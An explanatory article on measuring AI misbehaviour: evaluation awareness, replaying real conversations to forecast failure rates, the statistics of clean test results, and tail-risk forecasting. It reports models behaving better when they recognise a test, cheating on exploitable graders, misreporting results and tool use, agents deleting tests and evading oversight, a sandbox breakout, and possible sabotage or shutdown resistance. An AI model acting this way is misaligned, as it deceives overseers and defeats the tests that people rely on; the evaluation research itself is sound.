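Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 misbehaved less often when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a honeypot that offered an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line at the start of the prompt, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

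The apparent conflict with Hsu and Arnesen, who found that announcing an evaluation changed little, may come from the wording of peralice's line. It also includes what the benchmark measures, and "agent behaviour" is a strong hint to behave. The stated purpose of a test may therefore matter more than the fact of being in one.

On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. It misreported some of its solutions too, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, but is better at avoiding recognisable traps.

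peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The main comparison uses a single, rather obvious honeypot, so neither 34% nor 7% estimates how often the model cheats in use. Still, a company that saw only the 7% would have a badly flattering picture of how the model handles the same temptation without the label.

### Making tests more realistic

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys three kinds of remedy. Developers can keep information about evaluations out of the training data, suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, or make the test resemble real use. Suppression usually means altering the model's internal activity. Since a model may suspect several kinds of test and react differently to each, it is hard to know what the altered model's behaviour represents.

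*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a model's awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A perfect imitation of a company's email system may therefore not help if nobody would give an assistant the task being tested. Some cues are easier to remove, and in the same study, deleting instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

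Developers can also build tests from failures in real use. After its long-running model broke out of its sandbox, OpenAI turned that and similar incidents into evaluations, and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging because it is direct evidence that a score carried over to real use.

### Replaying real conversations

The most thorough reply to evaluation awareness is to stop writing test prompts and use real ones. Williams and colleagues, who published their study in June 2026, call this deployment simulation. It is the method behind OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. It has five steps:

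1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in an environment as close to the real one as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader for each, and calculates how often each occurs.
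5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and publishes how good the forecasts were.

Suppose a user asked the current model three questions about a tax return, and the second is sampled for the test. The new model receives the first question, the current model's answer to it and the second question, then writes its own answer. It doesn't receive the third question, because the user wrote that in reply to the current model's second answer.

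If a grader flags *K* of *N* sampled responses, the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour is

forecast rate = (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the sample contains no cases at all.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allowed it. When they replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2 itself, the fresh copy classed 5.1% of the results as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. Stated awareness and metagaming were also rare, somewhat rarer than in real use. Replays apparently contain very few signs that they are tests.

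### How good the forecasts were

Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with its published rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with them.

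The forecasts were better at predicting which way a rate would move. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's tests of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 comparable cases, all involving prohibited content, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model had failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

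The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
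| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best in the first row, where a developer could have learned before release that the new model would lie about its tools three times as often as the old one. It failed worst in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, far below the old rate, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

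That assumption proved hard to beat overall. Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be better than simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. They scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the actual count of *K* cases in *N* responses:

loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)].

The replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). It did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these two differences nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining gap in average loss.

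The replay was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects, which favours the assumption of no change. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it can't decide beforehand to use the replay for those and the old figures for the rest. Still, the old figures can never show that a new model is worse, so a developer has reason to run the replay even if its average error is no smaller.

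In the final analysis, the replay estimated six of nine rates better than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047). It had estimated eight of nine better (p = 0.006) before Williams and colleagues corrected an error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. They made this correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count the final result as confirmation. They had also improved the replay and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts from before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers disclose all of this, including a copying error in their own favour.

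### Why calculator hacking went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the replay differs from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model misbehaved at different rates in the replay than in real use, and this mismatch was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because software generated responses differently from the real service, a problem they have since fixed.

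The replay had done better with calculator hacking at an earlier stage. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of a simulated release would have found it before the model was released. But OpenAI ran that audit only in retrospect, and the result covers a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many other new problems such an audit would catch.

Tools remain the hardest part to imitate. An agent's next step may depend on files, web pages and services that have changed since the original conversation, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. That model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and network services it could read but not change.

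The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. However, the researchers had tuned the simulation against this judge over eight rounds, and both the simulation and the judge were based on GPT-5.4. A newer model might detect differences that this judge missed.

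### What a replay leaves out

A replay contains only what people have already asked. If a new model can control a bank account and the old one could not, no old conversation shows how the new model responds when someone asks it to do so. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after such a jump in capability. They also left out business accounts, programs that call the model directly, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. These may involve quite different risks.

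The replay is also a poor test of how the new model handles determined attackers. The sample may include people who tried to get round the old model's refusals, but they were responding to the old model. Someone attacking the new model will read its answer, change tactics and try again, whereas the replay stops after one response. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were measuring average rates in ordinary traffic. Developers still need red teaming to learn how a model holds up against someone who keeps trying.

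The sample size also limits how rare a failure the replay can detect. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, so a replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is one of several ways to estimate the rates of failures too rare for an ordinary sample to measure.

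Errors by the graders could go unnoticed because the same graders, built on GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If they miss half of all fabricated facts, they presumably do so both before and after release, and the forecast still looks accurate. Some graders also need to read the model's reasoning to detect deception, so they will work less well if models stop writing down what they intend.

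### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only a developer has a large, recent sample of its own users' conversations, but OpenAI acknowledges that governments, safety organisations and independent researchers also need ways to see how models behave in realistic conditions. Williams and colleagues therefore tried replaying the public *WildChat* conversations, which users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had three newer models each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

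The forecasts were useful but rough. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, while guessing would be right half the time. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for deception and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

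An outside evaluator could therefore use public conversations to roughly estimate which failures are common, and to compare different companies' models on the same material. But *WildChat* consists of old ChatGPT conversations, and Williams and colleagues point out that it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others.

Outsiders have begun to study agents by measuring what released models do. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and others from her own organisation, Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading oversight. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it could not convert. The sessions come from people who shared them and from a single organisation,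 so the rates may not hold for coding agents generally. The rates also do not predict what an unreleased model would do. An outsider who wanted to predict that would have to replay the sessions with the new model and recreate the files and tools it needs. Williams and colleagues say that public data would need separate validation before anyone relied on it for agents.

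## What a test with no failures can prove

Even a perfect score on an otherwise sound safety test may be weak evidence about rare failures, because a model that seldom fails will often get through a short test without failing.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the model's failure rate and *n* the number of trials. Each trial ends well with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, these probabilities multiply:

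chance of a clean result = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials will pass all of them with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%.

An evaluator who gets a clean result wants to know which failure rates it rules out. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, so

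*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. If one of the 520 had failed, the limit would be about 0.9%.

Statisticians say that the rate is below this limit "with 95% confidence", meaning that a model with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the various rates were before the test.

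A hypothetical service that answers 100 million queries a day with a model that fails once in a million would give about 100 harmful answers a day. Yet the model would have a 99.95% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

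In July 2026 Kaur, who also compared benchmark prompts with real queries, worked out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model fails either once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000, and considers the two equally likely. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*_high) / (1 − *p*_low)]ⁿ.

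If a system's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, then 520 trials with no failures are 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds by this number, so even odds become 0.77 to 1, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

The shift shrinks as failures get rarer. When both failure rates are small, the ratio is close to exp[−*n*(*p*_high − *p*_low)], which approaches 1 as the rates approach zero. A model that fails once in 100,000 trials and one that fails once in 200,000 will both almost certainly pass all 520 prompts, so a pass hardly helps tell them apart.

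The table gives the number of clean trials needed at different failure rates. Each shift in odds compares the rate shown with half that rate.

| Aim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of passing cleanly | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
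| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The necessary shift in the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall a hundredfold to justify release. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100, AdvBench has too few prompts to reduce the odds that much, though it can reduce them tenfold.

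Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in how people test AI models, but anyone can check these figures by hand. Her claim that no feasible benchmark can certify very rare harms is more debatable. She assumes a limit of 100,000 trials. With that many, a test with no failures could not even halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. But OpenAI's replays of real conversations used about 1.3 million trials across four releases, so the limit depends on the tester's budget.

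Her calculations also show when a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure. The next table gives the probability of the higher rate after 520 trials, starting from even odds.

| Rates compared | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% | 67% |

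When failures are common, their absence is surprising and therefore informative. With rates of 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000, a clean result moves the probability by 13 points, while one failure moves it by only four. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, even one failure favours the safer rate, because the test should produce about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. A clean result and a single failure are equally informative at about 1 in 750. Below that rate, a single failure is more informative than a clean result, and for very rare harms almost no other result would change anyone's mind.

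A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour. This may matter more than how often it fails if an attacker can reuse the prompt.

Comparing two models takes many more trials than putting a limit on one model's failure rate. A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose a developer halves a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% and runs 520 prompts on both versions. In Kaur's simulations, the improvement was statistically significant only 22.6% of the time. Reaching 80% power, a common target, takes about 3,679 prompts per version. The largest of the eight test suites she examined, with 2,100 prompts, reached 59.3%. Tests of these sizes could easily find "no significant change" when the new version fails twice as often as the old one.

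### Near-duplicate prompts

These calculations assume independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request. Golchin and Wetter found that nearly half of AdvBench's prompts were almost identical to another prompt. When they applied a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one request for help with a fraud will probably refuse a near-copy, so the copy adds little information.

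The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would be about as informative as the actual ones. If prompts come in families of average size *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, then

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Suppose a test's 520 prompts form 52 families of ten. With a correlation of 0.1 within families, the divisor is 1.9 and the effective sample is 274, which raises the rule-of-three limit from 0.57% to 1.1%. If the prompts in each family always pass or fail together, there are effectively only 52 trials and the limit is 5.6%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample in the rule gives only an approximation. She recommends a beta-binomial model because it represents the clustering directly. For a correlation of 0.1, that model gives a limit of about 0.8%.

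The correlation between questions is hard to estimate when the model passes all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard correction for clustered questions, based on how far each question's score lies from the average. If there are no failures, every score equals the average, and the formula gives a margin of error of zero however repetitive the test is. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from other models that failed some of the questions, or assume a cautious value.

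*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, which cut the effective sample roughly fortyfold, to about 130 questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to tell the three leading models apart. *DiagnosticIQ* tests capability, but a safety benchmark built from templates would have the same problem.

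Sampling several answers to each prompt also creates clusters. For its 2023 model card on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640. A reader can estimate how many prompts are risky but not how often a user would get a bad answer.

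### When a red team finds nothing

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. If a team with a high success rate finds nothing wrong with a new model, how strongly this suggests the model is safe depends on how often the team would also "break" a model that is acceptably safe.

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. In the first example, a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a model failure to shift the odds that far between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. In the second example, the team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but it succeeds against 85% of safe ones too, perhaps because it counts any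 detailed answer as harmful. Its results hardly distinguish unsafe models from safe ones, since a failure lowers the odds by only a third and a success raises them by about 6%.

Published success rates may also count different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on poor measurements.

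Trials are easy to overcount. If an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the model's last answer, that is one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person, or with a program that has no memory of the earlier attempt.

Measuring how often a red team would catch an unsafe model requires giving the team a model known to be unsafe. Such a model is called a positive control. Without one, nobody can tell whether a clean result reflects a safe model or a weak test. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. The study acknowledges that it might miss a model with this tendency, because the model might act only when it was confident of escaping detection, or wait for some other trigger.

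Researchers can build positive controls. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "model organisms", models that researchers have given a known flaw, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Outside auditors can also build model organisms to check a company's methods.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) checked a judge model before using its scores. The judge gave a known bad answer 0 for alignment and a known good one 95. It flagged none of 400 answers from the original model as misaligned, but about a quarter of the answers from a version trained to misbehave. These checks tested whether the judge would miss bad behaviour or flag harmless answers.

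A positive control also needs enough trials. If a red team finds a planted flaw in all ten of its attempts, its true miss rate for such flaws could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. And if the real model behaves better when it recognises the test, but the control does not, the control will overstate the test's sensitivity.

### Aircraft and cars

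Engineers faced the same arithmetic with flight software decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

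Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure,

probability of another *t* hours without one = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so an observer who has seen 1,000 good hours should give even odds on another 1,000. Likewise, 520 prompts without a failure justify roughly even odds that the next 520 will all pass, which is far less reassuring than a score of 100% sounds.

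*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did have fatal accidents at the same rate as American drivers, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, to estimate the rate to within 20%.

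A critic in a 2025 mailing-list discussion called the figure of 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation is about whether to allow mass use. That decision has already been made by the time 100,000 cars are on the road. Likewise, a chatbot developer that relies on monitoring after release decides to allow mass use before it has the monitoring data, although most chatbot failures are less serious than a fatal crash.

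Chatbots are much easier to test than aircraft or cars. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. A system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need 1.3 years of testing instead of over a million years. An evaluator can likewise run thousands of short conversations at once, so three million trials are feasible. Checking the answers is harder. If the scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people will have to read about 3,000 false alarms to confirm that there were no real failures. Long tasks that use tools are also slower and more expensive to repeat.

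### What prior knowledge adds

These numbers assume no prior knowledge of the system, but assessors always have some. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how prior confidence changes the mileage required. If an assessor is already 90% confident that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car is 100 times safer, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

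The method requires only one belief that the assessor can defend, and assumes the worst about everything else. Here it assigns the remaining 10% probability to cars that only just fail the requirement, since these are the hardest to expose.

The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that its model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If the developer is already 90% confident that the rate is no more than one in 100,000, about 750 trials without a failure are enough. If it starts with only 10% confidence, it needs about 5,200. In the first case, testing only raises the confidence from 90% to 95%, and most of the assurance comes from whatever justified the 90%.

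For cars, that justification might be a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately. A language model has no obvious equivalent, though a developer might point to its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record proves little. If an observer starts with no opinion about a development method, and it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four safe releases in a row, the probability that the next one is safe would be 5/6. This assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, which was not true of OpenAI's long-running model.

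An update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles it needed. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse still needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old one did. Developers of chatbots change their models often, so they can't simply add up failure-free results across versions.

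### When clean results lower confidence

Doubts about whether tests are independent can reduce the effective sample size. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that such doubts can also eventually make a cautious assessor less confident as the run of tests without a failure grows. Even a very reliable system should fail at least once in an enormous test. If it never does, the assessor may suspect that the test cases are all easy, or that the program checking the results misses failures.

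This reversal doesn't occur if the system might be free of faults, as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might be. But suppose an assessor is 70% confident that the system is faultless and gives a 10% probability to the trials being positively correlated. In the worst case, no number of clean trials can raise confidence that the system meets the required failure rate above about 87.5%, because a flawed system whose trials all pass together would produce the same record. In other cases, assuming independence makes little difference.

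An evaluator who suspects that a test is broken can check it directly instead of running more trials. If the scorer has passed a million answers, the evaluator can add some that are known to be harmful and see whether the scorer flags them. A few of these positive controls may be more informative than another million clean results.

### Where the failure rates come from

Applying the rule of three doesn't require guessing the true failure rate, but judging whether a benchmark is large enough does. Kaur calls her assumed rates "defensible rather than authoritative", and doesn't claim to know how often models give dangerous help with biological weapons, for example. The rate also depends on the prompts and the scorer, so a few hundred prompts chosen to provoke a failure may reveal one that is very rare in ordinary use.

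There is evidence that some failures are as rare as those in these examples. OpenAI's replays for GPT-5.6 predicted violations of its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a model would pass 520 representative trials without a failure 96% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a one-in-a-million failure rate, which an evaluator would miss with ten answers per prompt.

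## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot misstates the maximum dose of paracetamol once in every million times a customer asks. A tester who samples ten answers has a 99.999% chance of seeing only correct ones. This error rate is the question's elicitation probability. Researchers have found ways to estimate such probabilities from far fewer answers than it would take to see the failure. They can also forecast the highest elicitation probability among the queries users will send, which far outnumber those tested.

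### One query, many answers

The probability of one exact answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of six tokens at 0.1 each has a probability of one in a million. The model can calculate this in a single pass, without generating anything. But an answer that gives a wrong dose, for example, can be worded in thousands of ways, and nobody can list them all. To estimate the total probability of a wrong answer, the evaluator has to sample answers and score them. Getting within about 20% of the true figure takes roughly 100 observed failures, which requires about 100 million answers if the failure rate is one in a million.

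Sampling even 10,000 answers per request gives very different results from sampling one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper from April 2026, reports tests of five open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. The first column of figures is for a single answer per request, with the model always picking the most probable next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
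|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples the order reversed.

A judge model scored all these answers, and with so many tries, its rare mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, because even if all of Olmo's 17.9% were false alarms, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000. If it was roughly as reliable on the other models, most of Llama's failures were real.

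Because queries differ so much, a few of them can account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each fail once in a million answers and one fails once in 100. If the model answers each query once, that last query accounts for 91% of the expected failures. A larger deployment will usually contain worse queries than a small test because it draws more queries from the same population. Small risks can also add up when no single query is especially risky. If 100,000 queries each fail once in 100,000 answers, answering each one once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure.

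### Extending the tail to a larger deployment

A developer would like to know, from a test of 1,000 queries, how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow regularly enough with the number of queries to make a forecast possible. Their method has five steps:

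1. Draw test queries from the same population as the queries in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *e*, even if no answer has failed.
3. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *e*), which rises as *e* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. Extend the line. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be about where *S* = 1/*n*, which gives

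ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Undoing the conversion, *e* = exp(−exp(−ψ)), turns the score back into a probability. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of *b* reversed.)

In an invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries. To keep the arithmetic short, the line runs through two points instead of ten.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Score | Basis |
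|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −1.81 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.41 | forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 for every tenfold increase in queries. No test query failed more than once in 10,000 answers, but the developer should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that fails in about 1 of every 60 answers.

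The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel, ln *S* is close to a straight line in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues chose their double logarithm by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls as training grows. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments have to test whether elicitation probabilities behave this way.

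### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. They measured elicitation probabilities in two Claude models and the base models behind them. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, then checked its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability against up to 90,000 queries and its forecasts of the chance of at least one failure against simulated deployments of up to 500,000. They describe the span from fitted to forecast query counts as up to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

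The next table compares their errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
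| Chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000, averaged on a logarithmic scale. So the method usually gave a fair idea of the risk but sometimes failed badly. It did better with larger tests, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when it used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000.

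The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This is somewhat reassuring, because underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating when a developer is about to release a model.

In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a relevant keyword. The average error was only 0.17, probably in part because the probabilities being estimated were much larger, which leaves less room for error on this scale. In 75% of cases, the method also correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

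A second set of experiments had no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. The questions tested whether it would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had produced a probability above one half, which are the ones a developer would need a forecast for. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in real work.

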